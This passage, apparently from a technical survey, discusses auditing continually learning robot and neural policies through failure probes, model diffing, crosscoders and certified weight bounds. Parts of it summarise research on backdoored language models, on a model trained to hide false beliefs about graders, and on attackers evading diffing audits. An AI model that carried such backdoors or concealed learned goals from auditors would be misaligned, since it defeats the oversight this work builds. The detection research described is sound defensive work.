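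The alarm threshold also adapts, but only after successful runs, since an alarm is false only if the run succeeds. It rises after a false alarm and falls slightly after a success without one. This bounds the long-run rate of false alarms, but not the rate of missed failures. It could even be harmful if a maker used the monitor for safety while still labeling runs only by whether the task succeeded. Suppose the robot narrowly misses a person and then completes its task. If the monitor had sounded an alarm, the system would record it as false and raise the threshold. To avoid this, each run would need a separate label for whether it was safe. A monitor that keeps learning is itself a changing system, so an audit has to cover it too.

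Probes can fail when the robot's surroundings change, even if the policy's weights stay fixed. *SAFECAST* (2026) made failure probes more reliable by including altered scenes and reworded instructions when fitting the probes and setting their thresholds. *ActProbe* (2026) reads the policy's actions instead of its internal activations, so it doesn't depend on the network's internal patterns. The same simple probe worked in simulation and, without further training, on a Unitree humanoid. In a simulated task, it also ended failing attempts early while reinforcement learning was changing the policy, without reducing final performance. However, a policy that learns to move differently could presumably make this probe unreliable too.

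Even an accurate probe may detect something that the robot does not act on. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five vision-language-action models and found that linear probes could easily read the user's instruction from the activations. But in four of the five, the instruction influenced the movement less than the camera image did whenever the scene made the goal obvious. In one set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time with no instruction.

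To find out what the activations did control, the researchers recorded them during one task and inserted them into the network while the robot attempted another. The model π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. In tests on a real UR10e arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. The arm still let go at the recorded position in all 50 trials, sometimes after picking up the wrong block. The inserted activations apparently represented a movement to fixed coordinates more than an understanding of the task.

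Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on these models and found another reason not to trust reconstruction scores. In π0.5, one type of autoencoder reproduced over 95% of the variation in the activations, but when they replaced the real activations with its reconstruction, the average success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The autoencoder had averaged over a whole sequence of planned movements, so it lost the difference between approaching an object and letting go of it. The types of autoencoder that preserved behaviour varied between models, so an auditor cannot assume that a tool that works on one robot's policy will work on another's.

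These experiments compared different policies and did not follow one policy through a series of updates, but they do suggest an extra check for any monitor an auditor wants to keep using. If a probe detects the instruction "stop", the auditor should also change the corresponding activations to see whether the arm stops, and repeat this test after an update. Otherwise the probe may still correctly detect the instruction in the network while the robot keeps moving.

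## Can auditors examine the changes instead of the whole network?

When programmers revise a large program, their colleagues usually review only the lines that changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes model diffing as the same practice for neural networks. An auditor keeps a snapshot of the network that passed the audit, compares the robot's current network with it, and examines only the differences. Since fine-tuning mostly reuses a network's existing mechanisms, this should be much less work than a full audit.

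But a changed weight means nothing by itself, unlike a changed line of code, which a reviewer can read. Unchanged parts of the network can also have a different effect once the parts around them change. An auditor therefore needs ways to translate the changes into something a person can check. Researchers have developed several, nearly all for language models.

### Comparing weights

The most direct method subtracts the old weights from the new ones. For one layer, this gives a matrix Δ*W* that may contain millions of numbers. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits it into simple terms:

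Δ*W* = Σ_i σ_i · *u_i v_i*ᵀ

If the layer receives activations *h*, the update adds Σ_i σ_i (*v_i* · *h*) *u_i* to its output. Each *v_i* is a pattern that the changed layer responds to, *u_i* is what the update adds when that pattern occurs, and σ_i is the strength of the response. The auditor starts with the terms that have the largest σ_i. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 can produce at most eight terms per matrix, but full fine-tuning can spread the change over many more.

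Zhong and Raghunathan use the vectors *u_i* to build an alarm. It sounds when the activations on a new input match one of the vectors much more or much less closely than the activations on harmless inputs do. On language models with planted triggers, the alarm stopped up to 100% of the triggered requests with a false-alarm rate below 1%, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* by Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026). The alarm doesn't depend on words, so it could in principle also monitor the activations of a robot policy.

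Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the vectors into words. Later layers transform whatever a middle layer adds, so the researchers multiplied each *u_i* by a matrix *J* that describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. They ranked 72,558 words and word fragments by how strongly the result favours them. For a robot, the equivalent would be calculating how each *u_i* changes the joint commands.

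They tested this on versions of a language model with four billion weights. Each version had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One brought up whales whenever a prompt was about classical music. With the best version of *J*, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and the backdoor accounted for 20% to 50% of the training examples. A few bad recordings among thousands of good ones would presumably be harder to find.

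The team also trained control models on the same prompts but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. When the researchers trained it in with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control model as in the backdoored one, so the comparison had detected a change in how the model refuses, but not the backdoor itself. An attacker who knew which comparison an auditor would use could hide from it. However, the attacks that defeated weight comparisons did not defeat comparisons of activations and outputs, and the attacks that defeated those did not defeat weight comparisons, so an auditor should use both kinds.

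### Comparing activations and outputs

An auditor can also run both snapshots on the same inputs and average the difference in their activations at one layer:

δ = mean of (*h*_new(*x*) − *h*_old(*x*))

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this for the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They translated δ into words and also added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote, which exaggerates what the model learned. One model had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. When the team asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

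To measure how much this helps, the team had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of them when it had the activation differences and at most five test prompts, but for only 39% without the differences, even with 50 prompts. The fine-tuned models had 1 billion to 32 billion weights, a range that includes current robot policies.

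The traces seem to come from overfitting. When all training examples share a theme, a network can reduce its error by representing that theme all the time, even on unrelated text. Removing the direction δ from the activations of three models made all three worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. A robot that has folded towels for weeks might similarly show traces of towels in its activations while it looks at an empty hallway.

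In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare only a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, their program finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then identifies the tokens that appear most often across all positions. They tested it on a 70-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about automated graders, such as that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, and to conceal those beliefs. A single pass of the program pointed to at least a third of the beliefs.

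The results depended on which texts the team used. For example, words related to a belief about colour terms in Spanish answers appeared when the texts were Spanish or multilingual. A robot's auditor would likewise need recordings of both unusual situations and ordinary working days.

An even simpler method is to have a language model describe how two versions of a network behave differently. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved form of this method did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, so auditors may want to try it first.

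### Crosscoders

An average difference mixes together everything the network has learned, whereas a crosscoder separates it into features and sorts them by whether they appear in the old network, the new one or both. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), introduced crosscoders as a variant of the sparse autoencoder.

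An engineer runs each input *x* through both snapshots. From the two sets of activations together, the crosscoder calculates how active each feature *j* is, *f_j*(*x*). It then rebuilds each network's activations from the same features, but with separate directions for the two networks (leaving out constants):

*h*_old(*x*) ≈ Σ_j *f_j*(*x*) · *d_j*^old

*h*_new(*x*) ≈ Σ_j *f_j*(*x*) · *d_j*^new

Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty,

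λ Σ_j *f_j*(*x*) · (‖*d_j*^old‖ + ‖*d_j*^new‖)

which keeps most features inactive on any given input. The engineer then compares the lengths of the two directions. If both are long, the networks share the feature. If *d_j*^old has shrunk to zero, the feature looks new. The two directions may differ, so a crosscoder can recognise a feature even if an update has rotated it, which would make a frozen probe stale.

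Lindsey and colleagues called their results very preliminary and did not understand many of the features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model, which an auditor most wants to interpret, tend to respond to many unrelated things.

Many of the apparently new features also turned out not to be new, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The penalty causes this in two ways. Suppose that a feature for "hand near the gripper" has strength 1 in the new network and 0.15 in the old one. On an input where *f_j* is 1, the best length *d* for the old network minimises

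(0.15 − *d*)² + λ*d*

With λ = 0.4, the best length is zero, because any positive length increases the penalty more than it reduces the error. The same calculation gives the new network a length of 0.8. The auditor would conclude that the robot had just learned to detect hands, although the update only strengthened a feature it already had. The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into two entries, one for each network, because the penalty for the pair is the same as for a single shared entry.

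Minder and colleagues check for both errors by calculating how well a supposedly new feature explains the old network's activations. They compared the small language model Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The original kind of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as new, but most failed the check. The problem largely disappeared when the team replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features active in each batch of inputs.

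*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with a sparse autoencoder fitted to the old snapshot, trains it further on the new one and records which features move. New data can also move features, so researchers also train the autoencoder on the old network with new data and on the new network with old data, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. Features that appear only when both the network and the data are new probably come from the fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds a test for false positives that any auditor could repeat, comparing two identical copies of a model. The tool reported no differences between them.

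### Language models that read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about tiny networks directly from their weights, such as whether a network relies on a shortcut for particular inputs. The training set consisted of about 4,400 networks, many with deliberate but harmless defects and none with a backdoor. The team then tested the model on 100 other networks, half of which had backdoors.

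For one standard type of backdoor, the AUC was 0.93. The model detected 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of the healthy ones. When the team mixed four types, the AUC fell to 0.81. A hand-made statistic did slightly better than the model on the type it suited (0.927 against 0.889 in the mixed test) but was worse than chance on another (0.445).

The method needs no reference snapshot, so it could help if a maker has lost the audited version. But the networks had only about 2,000 weights, and Kabra and colleagues expect the approach to become impractical beyond a few million unless someone finds a way to compress the weights.

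General-purpose models can do something similar without special training. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests, along with the rules the networks should follow. The model named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired each of the 16, typically by changing three weights. However, it cleared only two of five healthy networks, and ordinary testing against the rules found every flaw.

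An experiment by Takehi and colleagues is closer to model diffing. In it, GPT-6 Astra could not identify from the weights which of two copies of a language model had learned to agree with its user. Each copy had 270 million weights, and many robot policies have more than ten times as many.

### A surviving circuit with a different effect

Even a correct account of what an update left unchanged can mislead an auditor. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a computer-security model built from the same Llama network. Both models judged whether scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, were malicious. The scripts came in 293 pairs, each with a malicious and a harmless script that contained the same suspicious commands.

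Fetterman swapped activations between paired scripts and traced the security model's decision to a few attention heads in layer 12. Swapping these heads' activations cut the model's margin in favour of the verdict "malicious" by about 81%. Llama used the same layer and early detector, so the security training had kept the circuit and changed how much each head contributed.

The security model scored 100% on a standard set of pairs, compared with 95.3% for Llama. But when Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they do, the security model missed 19 of 153, and Llama missed none. In the misses that Fetterman traced, the old circuit still responded to the malicious content, but other parts of the network reversed its effect before layer 13. An auditor who had only confirmed that the old circuit was still there would have approved the model.

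A different comparison did reveal a problem. Fetterman removed the telltale command from each original script and measured how each model's confidence changed. For one group of scripts, Llama's confidence in "malicious" fell by an average of 1.60 (in units of the model's internal score), while the security model's rose by 1.13. This difference flagged the group before anyone had tested a rewritten script, and the security model later missed all four scripts in the group that Fetterman had rewritten in one particular way. The security model also made mistakes in groups that the comparison had not flagged, so auditors can use the comparison to decide what to test first, but not to rule out problems in the other groups.

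An auditor could adapt this to a robot by editing the hand out of recorded camera images and checking how the gripper command changes in each snapshot. If a visible hand slowed the gripper before the update and speeds it up afterwards, the robot needs new safety tests.

### Many small updates

Suppose that a robot receives fifty updates and an auditor compares each version only with the one before. Every comparison might look harmless although the total change is large. The best remedy is to compare each version with the audited snapshot as well. The total change is the sum of the updates:

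θ₅₀ − θ₀ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₅₀

If each of fifty updates pushes the network slightly in the same direction, the combined push is fifty times as large as a single one. Unrelated changes partly cancel, so their sum is only about seven times as large as a typical change (the square root of fifty). A steady drift should therefore be easier to see in the total than in any single update.

Some evidence suggests that traces remain readable over a longer interval. Minder, Slocum and colleagues taught two language models five sets of false facts, then compared the results with versions from before the models' chat training. GPT-5 identified the false facts about as well as when it compared the models immediately before and after fine-tuning. But the models learned the false facts last, so the result doesn't show that an auditor could find a bad third update after 47 more updates.

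To find out which update introduced a feature, an auditor needs the network's intermediate versions, so the maker has to keep them. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through a series of snapshots, and an auditor could use the same method on the saved versions.

### Broad experience

Robots that do many different jobs may be harder to audit in this way than robots that practise only one. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that broad chat training left little or no readable trace. When they mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the narrow training data, GPT-5's average grade for identifying what a model had learned no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Two of the three models they tried still learned the false facts in the narrow data fairly well, so a faint trace does not mean the network learned little.

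Better tools can recover part of what mixing hides. Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment and found more relevant words than the activation method did at every ratio, up to two parts ordinary text to one part narrow data. GPT-5 also did better with their word lists. But they may have missed up to two thirds of the 52 hidden beliefs in the model they searched, so an auditor cannot treat finding nothing as evidence that nothing dangerous changed.

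### New units

Units that a maker has added since the audit have no counterpart in the old snapshot. An auditor can treat the missing weights as zeros, which shows what the maker added but not what the new units do. Comparing the outputs of the two versions avoids this problem, because it only requires that both choose from the same set of commands.

Crosscoders don't need matching units either. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* applied them to language models with different designs and modified them to find features that only one model has. Comparing a robot policy before and after it has grown by a few percent should be easier than comparing two separately designed models, though nobody appears to have tested this.

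The comparison is simpler still with CLARE, which leaves the original weights fixed. Its adapters and the system that selects them make up the whole difference, and an auditor can switch an adapter off to see what it contributes. (The next section discusses updates that a maker can subtract again.)

### What the maker has to record

Auditors can compare snapshots only if the maker has kept the old one. A policy with three billion weights takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a year of nightly snapshots needs about 2.2 terabytes, which is affordable. A network that changes several times a second would produce too many full copies to store. Its maker could instead log only the weights whose 16-bit values changed. Few change at each step, at least in the language models that Miahi and Belilovsky studied.

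Snapshots show what changed in the network. To work out why, an auditor also needs the recordings the robot learned from, their labels, the order in which the training program used them, and the program's exact version, settings and random seeds (the starting numbers that determine its "random" choices). Common training methods adjust each step using running averages of earlier gradients, so the maker has to save those averages too. If an outside body holds a digital fingerprint of every snapshot, nobody can later replace a snapshot unnoticed.

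With all this, an auditor could try to replay the robot's learning and check whether it produces the same network. Getting exactly the same weights is difficult because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the large numbers cancel first. Graphics chips do many additions in parallel and may not do them in the same order each time.

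Training can amplify such differences. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports experiments on pairs of language models that trained on the same data after one of each pair had received a tiny change, nominally between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ in size. If *F* stands for a fixed number of training steps and δ for the initial change, the gap afterwards is approximately

*F*(θ + δ) − *F*(θ) ≈ *DF*(θ) · δ

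where *DF* measures how sensitive the result is to the starting point. This holds only while the gap is small. The researchers therefore measured later gaps by actually continuing the training, for up to 2,000 steps.

A maker can reduce the problem by keeping the same type of computer available and by using software that always does additions in the same order, though such software is usually slower. If an exact match is still impossible, the auditor can replay an update several times with different seeds and check whether the robot's network behaves like the replayed ones. The auditor can also replay the update without suspicious recordings to see whether a fault disappears.

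Replay works best when a robot learns in batches from a fixed set of recordings, as with RECAP. If the robot learns while acting, its weights affect its next actions and therefore what it records. A replayed network that differs slightly might produce different actions, so the auditor has to feed it the recorded ones.

### Fleets that learn separately

The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained one shared policy, so an auditor could follow a single series of snapshots. If each robot learned by itself, there would be 96 series. Comparing every pair of robots would take 4,560 comparisons, but comparing each robot with the audited snapshot they all started from would take only 96.

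Checking only a sample of the robots is risky because, if five of the 96 have learned the same dangerous habit, a random sample of ten misses all five 57% of the time. But checking every robot creates more false alarms. A tool that wrongly flags 20% of healthy networks, as the weight-reading model did, would flag about 19 robots in every round even if the whole fleet were healthy.

In a fleet, however, the auditor can use the robots as controls for one another. If 95 robots have changed in similar ways and one has not, the auditor knows which to examine first. The comparison wouldn't reveal a fault that all the robots share, such as one caused by an error in the maker's labels.

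Networks that grow separately are harder to compare, because two robots may each add a unit in the same place, and the two units may do completely different things. Auditors can still compare the robots' outputs, but they can no longer match the weights unit by unit. If the maker later averages the weights of several robots to combine what they have learned, the auditor has to examine the result as a new version, because none of the robots has ever run that network.

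## Can learning be confined so that a safety property provably survives?

Comparing snapshots can reveal a problem only after an update has introduced it. A maker could instead set limits on the weights before the robot starts learning, prove that a safety property holds for every network within those limits, and stop training from crossing them. The property would survive whatever the robot learned, so an auditor would not have to recheck it after each update. Researchers have done this for small networks and for the last layer of larger ones. Other designs let the robot learn more freely, but with a weaker proof or none.

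### A box of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from a score φ(θ, *x*, *y*) that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*. The simplest score is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They then look for a region *T* of weight values, containing the network's present weights, such that

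E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in *T*

Here E is the average over all the inputs the network will face, and δ is the highest average the auditor accepts. Any such *T* is a certified region. If the network meets the requirement now, its present weights alone form a certified region, but one that allows no learning, so the researchers try to make *T* as large as they can. Because searching every possible shape is impractical, they use a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit.

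Keeping the network inside the box is easy. After each training step, a program moves any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit, an operation called projection. This works with any training method, and the guarantee holds for any training data, including data chosen by an attacker. But the robot won't learn to do the new task well if the weights that would solve it lie outside the box.

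When a network learns several tasks one after another, each task can have its own box, and the weights must stay inside all of the boxes at once. The remaining space shrinks with each task. A maker that has kept examples from the earlier tasks can regain some of that space by computing a new box around the current weights.

### Working out the limits for two weights

The proof relies on interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a network with two weights,

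*f*(*x*) = *w*₂ · ReLU(*w*₁ · *x*)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Suppose that the output is the speed of a robot arm in metres per second, the limit is 1.5, both weights are 1, and the input is 1. The arm moves at 1.

Now let each weight move by up to *r* in either direction. The hidden unit's activation then lies between 1 − *r* and 1 + *r*, and multiplying by *w*₂ gives a speed of at most (1 + *r*)². The property holds throughout the box if

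(1 + *r*)² ≤ 1.5, so *r* ≤ √1.5 − 1 ≈ 0.2247

The auditor must round this number down, because an allowance of 0.225 would permit a speed of 1.5006. If no update moves a weight by more than 0.01, the first 22 updates are safe without a new check, since together they can move a weight by at most 0.22. From the 23rd update on, the maker needs projection or a new proof.

Suppose next that the network grows. An engineer adds a second hidden unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0, so that the arm moves exactly as before. All four weights may now change, and the highest possible speed is

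(1 + *r*)² + *r*(1 + *r*)

This stays within 1.5 only if *r* is at most 0.1513, which allows 15 updates instead of 22. If the maker applied the old allowance of 0.2247 to the new weights as well, the arm could reach 1.775. The allowance also depends on when the growth happens. If ten updates have already raised both original weights to 1.1, the allowance falls to 0.086. So a proof for the old structure doesn't carry over to the new one, even though behaviour hasn't changed yet.

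The same calculation reveals the danger in the robot arm with weights of 10,000 described earlier, which matched an ordinary arm on every input until one training step doubled its speed near people. With a speed limit of 1.5 near a person, each weight may move by up to 0.151 in the ordinary network, but by only 0.000025 in the other. The harmful step moved a weight by 0.0001, so projection would have shortened it.

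### Larger networks

For a classifier, the program carries the ranges through the network layer by layer, then takes the worst case, in which the right answer gets its lowest possible score and every other answer gets its highest. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. To find a large box, the program alternately widens the limits and raises a penalty for breaking the requirement.

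Depth causes two problems. The first is a real limit of the network, because changes to the weights multiply from layer to layer. In the speed example, a chain of ten weights of 1 would have an allowance of 0.041, and a chain of fifty would have 0.008, less than a single update. The second comes from interval bound propagation, which treats ranges as independent even when they depend on the same number. Suppose that an activation *h* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and that two units in the next layer copy it. The difference between the copies is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up with each layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in a deep network the early layers may end up effectively frozen, with room to learn only near the output.

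### From a sample to a guarantee

Nobody can list all the inputs a network will face, so the researchers estimate the average from *N* examples that they held back from training. They then leave a margin for the luck of the draw. If φ lies between 0 and 1 and the auditor wants to be right with probability 1 − β, the proved worst-case average on the sample must not exceed

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 10% therefore has to prove that the rate on the sample is at most 6.1%. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.2 percentage points.

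The formula requires a random sample from the conditions of use, so it doesn't apply to a test set full of staged hazards, which many auditors would want. But a random sample may contain hardly any hazards. If a hand comes near the gripper in one recording out of a thousand, a network could fail on every recording with a hand and still have an error rate of 0.1%. An auditor could partly avoid this by defining a separate property for recordings that contain a hand, with its own random sample. Even then, the guarantee would cover only average performance under fixed conditions, so it would not apply to a robot that moves from a warehouse to a kitchen.

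### How much the networks could still learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues computed boxes for a whole network only on Split-MNIST, which divides pictures of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The network had two convolutional layers (which scan a picture for local patterns) and one further layer. Its accuracy was broadly competitive with that of standard methods for reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee.

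The hardest version of the test requires the network to tell apart all the digits it has seen, without being told which task a picture comes from. With a plain box, accuracy on the second task was 20%. The team then used a small sample of the second task to estimate which weights it would need, kept 82.5% of the weights fixed and gave the rest room to change, which raised accuracy to 73%. Without the sample, the best result was 39%. A maker who plans each new task can provide a sample in advance, but a robot that learns from whatever it encounters won't have one.

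On Split-CIFAR, which uses small photographs, the team trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on the first task and then retrained only its last layer, so the proof had to cover only that layer. In the version where every task asks the same question (animal or not) about different kinds of object, the method was more accurate than its rivals. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the rivals achieved in practice, as expected for a worst case.

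The language experiments had the same limitation. Five language models, some with billions of weights, turned texts into lists of numbers, but their weights stayed fixed. Only a single layer on top learned, first to recognise hate speech in one dataset and then in five others. A similar test used opinions in several languages. In both, the box guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task, though it sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new one.

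A robot maker could do the same by freezing the network that processes camera images and letting only the last layer learn. The robot could then adjust how it responds to what it detects, but it could not learn to detect anything new. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also suggest that such proofs could support updates that a regulator approves in advance, which a later section describes.

### A policy that chooses its own inputs

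A robot's actions affect what its camera shows next, so retraining its policy also changes the inputs an auditor averaged over. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) avoid averages. They require a function *U*(*s*, *a*) that equals 1 if action *a* in situation *s* could lead to an unsafe situation in the next step, and 0 otherwise. Their program lists every situation in which at least one action is unsafe. It then finds a box of weights throughout which the policy's preferred action is safe in every listed situation, and reinforcement learning on a new task must keep the weights inside this box.

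The tests used two small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to cross a frozen lake without stepping into a hole. The policies adapted to a new task and provably stayed safe on the original one. A common alternative, which only penalises changes to important weights, sometimes lost the safe behaviour, because a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

This supports the word "never" only if the list is complete. Engineers can label every square of a frozen lake, but not every image a robot's camera might record. The definition of *U* also covers only the next step. A heavy arm may need many steps to stop, so engineers would have to label an action unsafe if it makes a later collision unavoidable. The labels also describe the original task, and a safe action may become unsafe if the floor becomes slippery.

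### Learning inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also confines each weight to an interval, but takes the intervals from the file format. Makers often release language models with 4 bits per weight, so each weight has one of 16 values, multiplied by a scale it shares with its neighbours. If the possible values near a weight are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18, everything between 0.12 and 0.16 rounds to 0.14. The weight can move within that interval, called its cell, except for a small margin at each end. Rounding the updated weights therefore gives back exactly the released file.

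Training cannot leave the cell because of how the team writes each weight:

*w* = *ŵ* + *M* · tanh(*u*)

Here *ŵ* is the stored value, *M* is the distance to the nearer end of the cell, and *u* is what training adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1. Published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma language models still had enough room to learn 83% to 99% of a set of facts. The largest model had 27 billion weights, far more than anyone has covered with a certified region. A check of every constrained weight found only two failures in the whole study, each a single weight out of 1.4 billion.

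The method lets an auditor identify the baseline, because the maker ships each update as a separate file and can subtract it to restore the tested model exactly. But the updated model computes something different, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that tests of the released model still apply to it. For example, when they projected an update whose training had gone badly wrong into the cells, every weight was inside its cell, but the model's perplexity was about two million, so it could no longer predict text. In another experiment, six successive updates lowered the score on one common-sense test by 13.7 points.

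The room for learning also runs out. In models with 1.7 billion weights, each update after the first left about 78% to 85% of the room remaining before it. The team estimates that, over its lifetime, a file can absorb 2.3 to 3.4 times as much learning as it did from the first task. A model that has used up its room still passes every check on its weights but hardly learns. To continue, the maker has to round the weights to a new file, which the auditor then has to examine as a new baseline.

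In principle, the cells would become a certified region if someone proved a safety property for every network inside them. Nobody appears to have done so, and interval bounds would be very loose for networks this deep.

### Free growth behind a gate

A certified region needs a fixed set of weights, so it works poorly for a network that grows. Xie's SoftModel restricts neither the weights nor the structure. All learning and growth happen in a working copy, which replaces the version in service only if it beats that version in the comparison on recent held-out data described earlier. Xie calls this comparison a gate.

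Xie claims only that no version enters service with a lower score than its predecessor on the evidence available at the time. This does not limit forgetting, because hazards that occurred only last winter drop out of the comparison as newer examples arrive. Chance can also decide a close comparison. When two versions are equally good but make different mistakes, the candidate wins about half the time, so some accepted changes will not be improvements. An auditor could also require that a candidate do no worse than its predecessor on a permanent collection of hazards.

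Xie also warns that the gate relies on an honest operator. The same person or program supplies both the training examples and the held-out ones, so someone who corrupts both can get a worse version past the gate. Where this is a risk, Xie recommends taking the held-out examples from a separate source, and an outside auditor could provide them. Operators can also restore an older version without putting it through the gate again, which is another weakness.

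The networks were only kilobytes in size. On Split-MNIST, a growing network ended with about 7,100 weights on average and 58% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network that started at the maximum size. When the researcher gave the gate only worthless candidates, it rejected all of them in each of ten runs. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but deliberately worthless candidates are an easy case.

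### Limits on each answer

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, check individual answers instead of versions. The original network stays in the system, frozen, and a learned component alters its activations partway through. A separate checker then calculates how far those alterations could have moved the output through the remaining layers. If the result exceeds a budget, the system gives the original network's answer. For every possible answer *c*, the probability after the alteration satisfies

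*p*_new(*c*) ≥ e^(−*H*) · *p*_old(*c*)

This probability floor holds however bad the learned component is, and guaranteeing it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. In the main tests *H* was 1, so each answer kept at least 37% of its original probability. If a robot's original network gave "stop" a probability of 90%, the altered network would give it at least 33%.

The floor protects less against actions that were originally unlikely. A single answer can gain all the probability the others lose, so an action that started at 1% could rise to 64%. To keep it below 5%, *H* would have to be about 0.04. A second budget of 0.05 limits the average over all the answers in a call, but in a call with thousands of answers, one can still reach its individual limit. The guarantee is also relative to the original network, including its mistakes.

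The main tests used graph neural networks to classify scientific papers linked by citations. In the final audit of 2,048 calls, each covering 4,096 papers, the checker rejected the altered output 7 times. The prediction error rose by more than a set tolerance in 12 calls, compared with 159 when the learned update ran unchecked. Each call took 1.42 times as long as running the original network alone. The researchers also tried the method on image classifiers, molecules and tables of data, but not on robots.

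### Frozen weights and a readable memory

Keeping the weights fixed avoids the need to bound their changes. Mao (2026), in *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture*, argues that changes to weights interact in ways that make them hard to audit, trace to a cause and reverse. Mao's proposal, which is theoretical, is to make the weights read-only and put everything that changes in a buffer that engineers can save, compare and restore. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a working system of this kind for language models, in which the model retrieves a skill from memory, carries it out and rewrites it after seeing the result.

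*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) tested whether a robot loses much by this, using a simulated arm. A model with 31 billion weights had to guide the arm to within five centimetres of a cube. The model wrote down a lesson after each attempt, and before each new attempt it retrieved lessons from similar scenes, together with their pictures. Tu then trained adapters on the recorded attempts, including the content of the lessons in the training text for only some of them.

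Training on the lessons raised the success rate by one percentage point over training on actions alone, which could easily be chance. Giving one of the trained networks access to the stored lessons, without changing its weights, raised its success rate by 34 points. The original model, given the lessons but no adapter, succeeded 48% of the time. According to Tu, training taught the network an average correction, whereas the memory supplied one that fitted the situation.

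Each result comes from 100 attempts at one simple task. On a harder task, the memory helped by only six points, which again could be due to chance. Tu also limits the negative result to this training method and amount of data, and RECAP's gains in espresso-making show that a robot can improve by updating its weights from experience. Still, on this task, the option that is easier to inspect also worked better.

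Memories have their own risks. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a memory let language-model agents with frozen weights solve 22 of 84 tasks they had not solved before, and the stored experience also helped other models. If memories transfer that easily, one bad lesson could spread through a whole fleet. A lesson can also stop being true. *PhysMem* (2026) has a robot's planner verify a remembered experience before relying on it. Without this step, retrieval succeeded on 53% of tasks of medium difficulty, no better than having no memory. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) notes that some robots also store corrected programs for later use, which an auditor would have to review as software.

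A proof for such a robot would have to hold for every memory *m* it could accumulate. This may be feasible for the walking robot with eight adjustable numbers, because an engineer can run interval bound propagation over ranges of *m* just as over ranges of weights. Nobody can set such ranges for a growing library of texts and pictures. An auditor can read the library much more easily than weights, but still has to test what the network does with it.

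### Rounding in the deployed machine

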